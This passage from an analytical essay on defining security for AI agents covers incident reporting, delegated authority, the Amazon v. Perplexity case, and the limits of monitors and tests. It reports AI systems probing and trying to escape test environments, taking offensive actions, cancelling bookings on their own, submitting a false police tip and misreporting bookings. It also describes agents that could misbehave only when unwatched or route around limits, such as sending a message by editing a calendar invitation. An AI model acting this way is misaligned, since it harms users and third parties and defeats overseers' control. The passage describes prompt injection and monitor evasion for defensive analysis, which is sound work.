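Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to conceal evidence, which is evidence against treating these four cases as examples of Mallah's insider. But a mistaken belief that the systems were simulated does not fully explain the cases. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm.

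*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an ordinary security measure that Anthropic included in its response. A classifier detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, and the software then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The same measure would make sense if an outsider had taken control of the model.

### Reporting, testing and liability

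The definition of an incident can determine who learns about a failure. A duty to report only attacks would not have covered the false tip that Claude submitted on 18 July, because no attack had occurred. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Mallah wants mandatory reports from companies whose agents exceed a certain capability or scale of use. He argues that voluntary reporting will always be incomplete because companies have reasons to keep quiet. The volume of reports would be a problem. If 10 million users each gave an agent one task a day and one task in 1,000 went wrong, the provider would have 10,000 failures to report every day. A workable rule would need a threshold based on severity, such as irreversible loss, exposure of sensitive data or access to someone else's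 system. The rule could then apply whether or not an attacker was involved, and companies could report serious failures before they knew the cause.

In testing, however, the cause of a failure matters a great deal. Testers can measure how often an agent cancels bookings it should keep by running it many times on ordinary requests. To find out whether a hotel can steer the agent's choice, they need people or software that actively look for a way. Mallah argues that neither method would reveal an agent that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing. He recommends covertly monitoring agents for long periods under realistic conditions and looking for signs such as collecting more data than the task requires.

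If a company assigns all of an agent's tests to a red team, a group that plays the attacker, it may overlook mistakes on ordinary requests. A reliability team running all the tests may report a low average failure rate for an agent that any determined attacker can control. This is the strongest practical reason to separate failures that need an attacker from those that don't, whether or not the company calls both kinds security failures.

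Whether a failure counts as a security failure matters less for liability. Mallah argues that US law on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud already makes developers and deployers liable for harm their systems cause, and he wants the authorities to confirm this. Computer-fraud law may be an awkward fit, since it mostly concerns people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission. Negligence law fits better because liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a company can be careless about both attacks and mistakes.

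An attacker still affects how responsibility is shared. When hidden text makes an agent send a passport scan to a stranger, the provider can blame a criminal, and the dispute is about whether the provider's defences were good enough. When the agent cancels a booking by itself, only the user and the provider can share responsibility. The provider may argue that the user gave the agent access to her bookings and asked it to sort out her travel.

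### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Experiments cannot settle how people should use the word "security". A company could reserve it for attacks without much harm if another team had the authority and tools to prevent failures that involve no attacker. Still, the answers to several factual questions would make one definition more useful than another.

It is an open question whether agents' failures behave like accidents or like attacks. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a particular route blocked. If the failures are random errors, blocking the route should remove most of the failures that used it, but if the agent searches for alternatives, many will reappear by another route. Anthropic's cases show that this can happen but not how often. If it happens often, that would be a good reason to design every important limit as if an adversary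 were testing it.

The choice of definition also depends on how much the remedies for attacks and mistakes overlap. Least privilege, approval for irreversible actions and reliable records should reduce both. Training a model to ask about ambiguous requests helps with the email example but does little against a hidden instruction that seems clear. If the same controls work against most serious harm, separate programmes will duplicate work and leave gaps between them. Otherwise, specialists using the narrower definition will focus on the problems they know how to solve.

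A public record of incidents would help with both questions if it listed each incident's cause, the agent's permissions and the control that failed. The best-documented cases currently come from companies that chose to search their own records and publish what they found.

Until such evidence exists, one compromise is to count a property as security if it must hold even when someone or something searches for a way around it. A violation would then be a security failure whether or not an attacker caused it. A rule against cancelling bookings without approval would qualify, and the agent's well-meant cancellation would violate it. An agent that misread an ambiguous request would have made an ordinary mistake, unless it also got past a limit that should have stopped it.

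## Whose permission makes an agent's action authorised

A rule that an agent may cancel bookings only with approval is incomplete until it specifies whose approval. The user can approve cancelling her own room, but if her employer paid for it, the employer may want a say too. The hotel may not allow software to use its website, and a colleague who planned to share the room hasn't agreed to the cancellation. Saltzer and Schroeder treat an action as unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. That test works best when only one person has control.

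### How people lend an agent their authority

The easiest way to let an agent use a user's account is to give it the password. Letting it work in a browser where she has already logged in has much the same effect, because the browser holds a session cookie, which the website uses to recognise her. Either way, the agent can do almost everything she can, and she can't easily shut it out without logging herself out or changing her password.

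Giving an agent's provider an access token is somewhat safer than giving it a password. The user approves access on a screen run by, say, her email company, which then issues the token to the provider. The provider never sees her password. OAuth, the standard behind many of these screens, lets a token carry limits called scopes. But a scope may be as broad as reading and sending all her mail, and some tokens last for months.

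In *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a working group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems, ahead of any new technical exploit. A website's log records which credential was used for a request, but not who or what used it. If an agent cancels a hotel room through the user's own login, the log shows that the user cancelled it. An investigator can't tell from the log whether she changed her mind, the agent misjudged, or the agent followed instructions hidden in text it read.

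The group's members report that private equity firms let AI assistants read confidential deal documents under partners' logins, and that insurers' AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These observations do not show how common the practice is, but the problem they describe would arise wherever people share credentials. It also weakens other defences. For example, software that looks for stolen accounts relies on each login belonging to one person with fairly steady habits.

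The foundation's main recommendation is to give every agent its own identity, cryptographically linked to the person or organisation it acts for. The agent's credentials would cover a narrow task and usually expire within minutes. The user or her employer could revoke them immediately without affecting her own account.

The foundation also wants users to set policies in advance instead of approving each action. That advice needs better evidence, because in Yan's experiment the people who set rules in advance let through more unwanted actions than those who answered every prompt.

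### When one agent hires another

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and each transfer can make it harder to tell where the authority came from. In the foundation's example, a request goes from a person to her own agent, then to a specialised agent, and then to an outside company's agent. The service that finally handles the request may receive only the last agent's name.

Suppose the user needs a room for three nights, so her limit of 150 euros a night comes to 450 euros. Her agent hires a travel company's booking agent, which in turn hires a payment agent. Their permissions should shrink along the way:

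| Who holds the authority | What it covers | Most it may spend | Valid for | May it delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's agent | Read her arrival time, book one room, write to the organiser | 450 euros | One hour | Yes, through two further agents |
| The booking agent | Book one room in that city on those dates | 450 euros | 20 minutes | Yes, to one further agent |
| The payment agent | Pay the chosen hotel once | 390 euros, the room's price | Five minutes | No |

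The booking agent never receives access to the calendar or mailbox, so an attacker who takes it over can't use its credentials to read them. An agent can delegate only actions it is allowed to take, so if Aₙ is the set of actions allowed to the nth agent in the chain, then Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ. Researchers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a number K that limits further delegation, so an agent with K = 0 can't delegate to another agent.

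*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how software can enforce the narrowing. Each agent signs the token it passes on. Before an action, the software works back from the last token to the original grant, checking that every signature is valid, that each token stays within the limits of the one before it, and that nobody has revoked any of them. If the user withdraws her agent's authority, the payment agent's token fails the next check.

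Existing standards only partly control how authority passes between agents. OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of parties, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, reports that when one agent handed work to another under a common protocol, no mechanism verified the first agent's authority or limited the second's.

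Attenuation alone does not cap total spending. If the user's agent hires two booking agents to search in parallel and gives each a token with a limit of 450 euros, both can stay within their limits and together spend 900. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that *AIP* treats its budget as a ceiling on each token and leaves total spending to other software. To keep the total within 450 euros, the agents would need either a shared running balance or separate limits that add up to no more than that amount.

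A chain of valid tokens can also permit an action the user didn't want. She may have asked for a quiet hotel near the venue, which her agent shortens to "a room under 150 euros" when it passes the request to a booking agent. The booking agent then has valid authority to book a room above a nightclub. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. It finds that a few early proposals favour narrowing authority at each step, but that nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and still clearly enough for users.

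### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perfect tokens would prove that the user had authorised an agent, but a website's operator might still refuse to deal with the agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about such a refusal. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The customer's browser then communicates with Amazon.

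In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet agent as Google's Chrome browser. By his account, Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity had released a version that got past the block.

Amazon argued that agents must identify themselves and that websites may decide whether to admit them. Kaba cited reports that prompt injection worked on Comet, which could put customers' data at risk. He also complained that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.

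Perplexity replied that customers' login details stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Customer Experience Dive reported that Perplexity framed the dispute as being about the customer's choice of helper, saying Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Amazon is developing its own shopping agents, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

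Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On her reading, the customer's permission was not enough to authorise access. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

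On 4 August, the appeals court overturned the order. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges held that the customer had, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser.

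The court decided who had entered Amazon's computers, but it left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore does not establish that a customer's permission is always sufficient. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now take action against the customers, in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

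The court also left open what would happen if a provider's servers contacted the website directly. A customer might not notice any difference between that design and Comet's, and she would have given the same permission in both cases. The route the data takes may matter under an anti-hacking law, but it is a poor basis for deciding whose permission an agent needs.

Contract law may give websites more power than the anti-hacking law does. Ropes & Gray report that LinkedIn tried to use the anti-hacking law to stop the data company hiQ from copying public profiles, but hiQ won at the Ninth Circuit. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

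On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the continuing lawsuit on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon can show that the facts differed from those the judges considered, the reasoning of the August ruling may no longer apply.

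Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told customers in a message that the agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. It also said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords.

The dispute shows a drawback of the separate agent identities that the OpenID Foundation recommends. Once an agent identifies itself, a website can hold it accountable but can also block it. The website could block an agent because it has been hijacked or because it compares the site's prices with a competitor's. Perplexity declined to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant.

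### Instructions from people who are not the user

Agents often receive requests from people they don't work for. A conference organiser might tell the hotel agent that the venue has changed, or ask for the user's travel itinerary. The agent can use the news to change its search, because the user wants a room near the venue, but the organiser's request doesn't authorise it to send the itinerary. Agents that don't distinguish information from permission are easily misled, as confused deputies are. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested complied with most requests from people who did not own them, and disclosed 124 email records.

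Obeying only the user would prevent some of this, but the agent would still need to know how to treat everyone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied agents with one user and a shared goal, and neglected agents that must defend a user's interests against the person they are talking to, such as when disputing the user's phone bill. However, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reports that measures to protect the user's private information and stated positions can make agents refuse legitimate requests too often.

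Authorisation is also harder to determine when several people have real authority over the same agent. If the user's employer pays for the trip and limits rooms to 120 euros, her own limit of 150 euros can't alone determine what the agent may spend. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes an "all-of" rule, under which everyone with authority must agree, from an "any-of" rule, under which one person's agreement is enough. It warns against letting software default to "any-of" when nobody has chosen that rule. In the hotel example, an "any-of" rule would let the user override her employer's limit just by asking.

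*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) handles conflicts between users with two firm constraints. The agent may not favour a request from someone with less authority over a conflicting request from someone with more, and it may reveal a person's information only to people the policy allows to see it. This works when someone has already decided who ranks above whom. An employer may reasonably have more say than an employee over the price of a room, but that does not entitle the employer to read about her medical appointment.

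The OpenID Foundation describes a harder case, in which an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Suppose only three of them may read a salary file. If the agent combines everyone's permissions, it may show the salaries to all twelve, but if it uses only the permissions they share, it can't help the three. One solution is to fetch the file using the permissions of whoever asks, and post only what everyone present may read. The agent could then answer one of the three privately but not in the channel. FIDES combines its lists of permitted readers in the same way.

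### People who never agreed to anything

An agent can also harm people who have given it neither instructions nor access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that places forty before anyone checks. The orders can take revenue from a competitor, or endanger workers if their safety depends on the goods. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality and usually propose liability or regulation to address it.

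The person harmed may not know that an agent was involved. The Philadelphia police didn't know when they received Claude's false tip. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent had done. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that an agent should disclose what it is, so that people can decide whether to deal with it. Disclosure helps a hotel clerk talking to the agent, but not a guest who loses a room because of what the agent did.

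A contract between the user and the provider can't settle what they owe to strangers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under English law, a stranger the contract doesn't cover has to rely on general rules such as negligence. When several agents together cause harm, it is still unclear how those rules interact with the contracts between the companies involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that no liability rule can work without a record connecting the harm to the decisions that caused it, which is another reason to stop agents from acting under their users' logins.

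### Three rules for permission

**The user's permission suffices.** Under this rule, the agent may not send the user's passport scan to a stranger, tell the organiser about her medical appointment, or cancel her other booking, because she agreed to none of these. If she approved, it could book through a site that bans agents, or charge a 150-euro room to a company card with a 120-euro limit. The rule is simple because the agent has only one person to ask, but it lets her give permission for things that aren't hers.

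**The resource owner must also agree.** This rule would forbid both the booking on the site that bans agents and the charge to the company card. The employer clearly controls its card, but who owns an online account is less clear. Amazon owns the servers, but the customer has a strong claim to her own order history. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* makes this point when it objects to using hacking laws against tools that automate people's access to their own information.

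If site owners can refuse agents for any reason, a hotel chain could exclude every agent that compares its prices with other chains' prices. A narrower rule would let owners require agents to identify themselves, limit how fast they send requests and block unsafe ones, but not exclude agents just to avoid competition. That seems a better rule for accounts that customers already have the right to use, although somebody would have to judge whether an owner's security reasons were genuine.

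**Affected third parties have a claim.** The claim has to be limited to interests that deserve protection, such as safety and private information. Requiring advance consent from everyone affected would forbid almost every booking, because each one takes a room that another guest could have had. Under the limited claim, the agent would not be authorised to tell the organiser that the user's colleague will be late because of surgery, even if the user approved the message and the email company allowed agents.

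None of the three rules deals well with the steered booking. The user allowed a room within her budget and the hotel was willing to sell it, so the objection must be that deception invalidated her permission. Similarly, if the agent favours a hotel that pays the provider, it is unclear whether she permitted this by accepting terms of service she probably never read. The false report of a booking is wrong regardless of who gave permission.

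Before the agent acts, software can check whether the user and the resource owner have given permission, because it can identify both of them. It usually can't identify everyone else the action might harm. Protecting those people requires fixed limits on what any user may authorise, as well as notice and compensation afterwards.

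## Which of these properties can be specified, enforced and measured

Software can check a price before a payment leaves the user's account, but it has no comparable way to check that a message is appropriate or that a recommendation is loyal to the user. Some engineers therefore want to reserve "security" for properties that software can enforce, because a company can promise the others without being able to deliver them. Their opponents answer that users need protection from these harms whether or not current tools can prevent them.

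Specifying a property means stating exactly what it allows. Enforcing it means stopping every violation before it takes effect, and measuring it means estimating how often violations happen. Some of these may be possible for a given property while others are not. For example, the rule that an agent's choice doesn't depend on who pays its provider can be written in one line of mathematics, but a reference monitor that observes one booking at a time cannot enforce it.

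### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved a limit on any mechanism that observes a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the policy, as reference monitors and firewalls do. Such a mechanism must decide based on what the program has done so far in the current run, without information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

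The monitor must therefore evaluate each run separately. It cannot allow a forbidden step even if later steps might make up for it, and it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions prohibit some identifiable bad event. Computer scientists call them safety properties, a technical term unrelated to the distinction between safety and security.

A price ceiling is a rule of this kind. The bad thing is a request to pay more than 150 euros a night, and the monitor can block it. The monitor can enforce a ban on cancelling bookings without approval in the same way. Such rules can also depend on earlier actions. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read one.

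A monitor cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before serving her, but the seller can still stop working, and no finite wait proves that the service will never come. Similarly, a monitor can stop an agent from booking the wrong room but cannot guarantee that it will book a room at all. Software that can take actions as well as block them could at least alert the user if no reservation exists by six o'clock.

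The monitor also misses leaks, because whether a message leaks information depends on when else the agent would send it. Suppose an agent tells a conference organiser that the user will arrive after five. If the agent sends this message every day, the message reveals nothing about her calendar. If it sends the message only on days when she has a medical appointment, anyone who knows the pattern learns about the appointment. The message is the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only one run cannot tell which agent sent it.

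A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every message after the agent reads private data. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and that the strictest possible rule forbids everything. Information flow control prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless runs, which helps explain why agents that use it complete fewer tasks.

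### Properties that compare several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of rules that no single run can break. An ordinary property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies a whole system, treated as the set of all its possible runs. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe. Another is an average response time below one second across all runs, which one slow run does not violate.

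Restricting what a program may do never breaks an ordinary property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Engineers who tighten an agent's policy therefore can't assume that every kind of protection will still hold.

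Two runs are enough to demonstrate many leaks. A tester can run two copies of a system with the same public inputs and different secrets, and treat any difference in their public outputs as a violation. This turns a question about pairs of runs into an ordinary safety property of the two copies treated as one system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for violations involving any fixed number of runs.

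Loyalty has the same form as noninterference, with the provider's commercial arrangements in place of the secret. Its condition, C(r, u, p) = C(r, u, p′), compares two bookings that differ only in who pays the provider, so no single booking can violate it. Output integrity also compares bookings, but there the wording on the hotels' pages differs and the legitimate facts stay the same.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to agents, using the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. The assistant offers ten o'clock in a run where a busy slot in her calendar is an ordinary meeting, and eleven in a run where the same slot is a confidential interview. She is free at both times in both runs, so each offer is acceptable alone, but which time the assistant offers depends on the secret.

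Under their rule, two runs with the same public inputs and the same permitted view of the private data must disclose the same things. They prove that a monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation, however intelligent it is. A single run always agrees with itself, so on its own it complies with the rule, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run can never flag anything.

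Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the assistant's steps. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth objected in 3 trials, but it also objected in 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time, and the other, Llama-4-Maverick, detected it in 17 of 30 trials. Because the researchers constructed this leak, the experiment does not show how often agents leak information this way. They found no such leak in 80 trials of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

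Their first analysis of that agent had reported a leak, but the offered times turned out to be identical, and the software had detected a difference in phrasing. An auditor who compares runs must therefore decide which differences matter before counting them.

To detect such violations, a developer can accept false alarms, compare runs in a later audit, or compare them while the agent works. The developer can also prevent violations by withholding the private reason from the part of the system that writes the message, much as AirGapAgent's minimiser does. A provider could likewise keep its commission data from the model that ranks hotels, though outsiders would need some way to verify this.

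Agents also vary their answers at random, so two bookings may differ by chance, and an auditor has to compare frequencies over many runs. Suppose an agent picks a certain hotel in 50 percent of runs without a commission and 60 percent with one. By a standard sample-size calculation, an auditor needs about 385 runs under each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If the commission raises the share only to 52 percent, the auditor needs about 9,800 runs per condition. A provider that handles millions of bookings could profit from a bias too small for most outside testers to find.

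### True reports and appropriate disclosures

A false report of a booking is a violation within a single run, but the evidence is in the hotel's records, outside the agent. A receipt fetched from the hotel's server can expose the false report afterwards, but this check is only as reliable as the server and covers only claims that can be compared with a record.

An inappropriate disclosure may also occur in a single run, as when the agent mentions the medical appointment. Such a disclosure is hard to specify. A policy can name a calendar field and a list of recipients, but formal languages have no built-in term for "health details that the organiser doesn't need". Somebody has to supply that norm and translate it into facts that software can check.

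### From a request to a formal policy

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a translation of ordinary-language instructions into a formal policy is correct if the instructions and the policy permit the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. The paper calls this condition mutual entailment.

For the request "book a hotel under 150 euros a night", a policy that permits a 140-euro room and refuses a 160-euro one is correct in both cases. For a room at 145 euros plus a 10-euro city tax, there is no agreed answer to compare with the policy's, because the request doesn't specify whether the limit includes tax. Software that checks the translation from request to policy must first interpret the request, and may misinterpret it. The paper concludes that any automatic check is itself probabilistic, and it identifies three open problems.

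**Grounding** means connecting the words in a policy to things the software can recognise. Somebody must define "sensitive", "trusted site" and even "send". Schneider noticed this difficulty in conventional programs. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every route, and some routes may be hard to find. In Anthropic's example, an agent used such a route when it sent a message by editing a calendar invitation.

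*ActGov* (2026) addresses grounding with a finite vocabulary. A language model sorts the context into predefined values and proposes rules, which separate software can verify before the agent runs. The finite vocabulary makes the policy easier to analyse, but the policy cannot express a norm that needs a distinction the vocabulary lacks.

**Checkability** is whether restricting N and P can make the comparison reliable. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code turns the forms into a policy. A model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that look wrong. This can catch a mistranslation, but could miss it if the model misreads the sentence the same way both times.

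*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses a more modest standard, counting a policy as correct if it compiles and passes automatic checks and tests. The paper distinguishes this from full equivalence to the original intent. Passing tests is useful evidence, but tests that omit the city tax will not show how the policy treats it.

**Synthesis** is the problem of building a translator with a known limit on how far P can depart from N. The translator must also update P as the task changes, for instance when the conference moves to another city. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that language models write formal statements with valid syntax far more often than with the right meaning. On one benchmark of planning problems, valid syntax reached 96.1 percent, but GPT-4o expressed the intended problem only 24.8 percent of the time. Current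 models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so this score is a poor guide to their performance. Even a higher score would not be a guarantee, and the survey finds that neither asking users to clarify nor breaking requests into parts provides one.

Automatic translation can still improve on handwritten rules. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) covered substantially more of a medical benchmark's written instructions than earlier hand-coded rules did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each relevant requirement has at least one formal rule, because a monitor cannot enforce a condition that the policy omits. Neither kind of coverage proves that the rules express what their authors intended.

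### Defining AI security with a game

Cryptographers avoid some of this vagueness by defining security as a game. An adversary with stated powers tries to achieve a stated goal, and a scheme is secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than a baseline such as random guessing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition for AI systems.

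They start with a predicate φ, a function that returns 1 if a result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. In a simple version of the game, the adversary can inspect the finished model but cannot alter its training:

1. The game trains the model on data drawn from the available sources.
2. The adversary examines the model and chooses a prompt and a context, meaning the other material the model will read.
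3. The model produces a result.
4. The adversary wins if φ(prompt, context, result) = 0.

Models also fail when nobody attacks them, so the definition subtracts those failures. If p is the probability of an acceptable result without an adversary, the adversary's advantage is

Advantage = Pr(adversary wins) − (1 − p).

If an agent gives acceptable results 95 percent of the time in ordinary use, and an adversary can make it fail 30 percent of the time, the adversary's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A system meets the definition for a limit ε if no efficient adversary has an advantage greater than ε. An agent that fails half the time in ordinary use could meet it if attacks didn't raise its failure rate, so the definition needs a separate requirement that p, the rate of acceptable results in ordinary use, be high.

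A fuller version lets the adversary tamper with the training data and excludes trivial wins, such as teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. Villa and colleagues also prove that if one system proposes results, another accepts or rejects them, and each is secure for its part of φ, then the combination is secure for the whole of φ. This supports building agents from separate parts, but the developer still has to show that each part is secure.

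The main weakness is φ, the test of whether an agent's message was useful and harmless, which Villa and colleagues describe as "not implementable". In a typical encryption game, the adversary guesses a hidden bit, and anyone who knows the bit can tell who won. No program can determine in general whether a message passes φ. The game makes the definition of security precise but doesn't specify what counts as useful and harmless.

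The predicate φ also applies to only one result at a time. Villa and colleagues argue that every confidentiality problem reduces to whether the prompt, context and result satisfy φ. The scheduling assistant is a counterexample because it leaks information even though each of its two offers is acceptable alone. A predicate that accepted only the earliest free slot would remove the leak, but it would also reject harmless choices.

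*AgentSecBench* (2026) makes such games measurable by narrowing the adversary's goal. In one of its three games, the adversary edits a document to include an instruction to output a random marker, and succeeds if the model outputs it. Software can check this without judging usefulness or harm. But an agent that never outputs the marker might still book the attacker's hotel.

Another approach, in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), is to check whether an agent can leak anything that a reference system for the same task could not. Suppose the reference tells a visitor whether a guess at a secret code is right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The agent can still meet the basic definition, because for any two codes, some guess would also distinguish them through the reference. The definition covers all possible inputs, but a user would care greatly whether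 the agent reveals the result of one guess or the whole code.

### What 300 clean runs prove

When developers can't enforce a property, they rely on tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a random failure rate is at most 1 percent.

More generally, n clean runs put an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate p. At that limit, the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to choose the number of runs in a benchmark of agent reliability. The 80 clean trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 are consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7 percent. A tester needs about 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

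The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, but three hundred versions of the same request may amount to far fewer independent trials. Kaur finds that existing benchmarks are large enough to measure common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

These limits do not cover an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that finite tests also cannot rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed them before attacking.

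Skilled attackers can nevertheless make tests more informative. Kaur considers a testing team that breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The 90 and 10 percent figures are illustrative. A developer would have to estimate the actual rates by trying the team on systems whose weaknesses are already known.

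### Whether security must be enforceable

A good practical reason to reserve "security" for enforceable properties is that a user who hears that an agent is secure may stop checking what it does. If the claim rests on a low leak rate in invented scenarios, she may trust it as much as a price ceiling that software applies to every payment. Some developers already avoid this confusion. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for controlling agents' tool calls, describes a form of noninterference as "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

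Enforceability is a poor definition of security. Schneider defined security policies without reference to enforcement, since his result would otherwise have been circular. His definition includes restrictions on information flow, even though no monitor can enforce them exactly. Leaving them out would remove much of confidentiality, one of the three classic aims of security.

Requiring formal specification would cause a similar problem. Clarkson and Schneider knew of no formal account that covered confidentiality, integrity and availability together, and noted that the three overlap. For example, if one person cannot read another's file, the file is confidential from the owner's point of view and unavailable from the other person's. Security engineers have pursued all three for decades without an agreed formal definition of them.

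Enforceable rules can also create false assurance. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which proposes explicit rules for agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a monitor will apply a wrong rule as faithfully as a right one. A perfect price ceiling is little comfort to a user whose agent has told the organiser about her illness. The more defensible course is to keep loyalty and appropriate disclosure among the aims of security, and to state with each claim whether software blocks violations, detects them afterwards or only estimates their frequency. For the hotel task, the strongest guarantees currently look like this:

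| Property | Strongest available guarantee | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than 150 euros a night | A monitor blocks every payment above the limit | The policy must define the price, including taxes, and cover every way to pay |
| The agent cancels nothing without approval | A monitor blocks cancellations that lack approval | The user may approve without reading, and the agent may find an unguarded route |
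| The passport scan reaches no stranger | Information flow control blocks unapproved recipients | Strict labels also block useful actions, and exceptions need a trustworthy decision |
| The agent reports bookings truthfully | Software compares the report with the hotel's records | The records may be wrong, and many claims have no record |
| The agent discloses only what suits the setting | The part that writes the message receives only selected data | Someone must supply the norm, and the selection may be wrong |
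| Hidden text does not steer the choice | The agent takes each fact only from approved sources, and testers compare runs with altered pages | Approved sources may be false, and new attacks may succeed where tested ones failed |
| Payments to the provider do not steer the choice | Auditors compare many runs with and without a commission | Small biases need thousands of runs, and outsiders need the provider's cooperation |

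## Research agendas, threat models and standards built on the wider concept

Companies and governments have had to decide what to test and fund before researchers agreed on what agent security means. Between June 2025 and September 2026, four groups published lists of threats or research problems that go beyond stolen and altered data. The groups disagree about agents that do harm on their own, and only one clearly treats an agent's maker as a possible source of harm.

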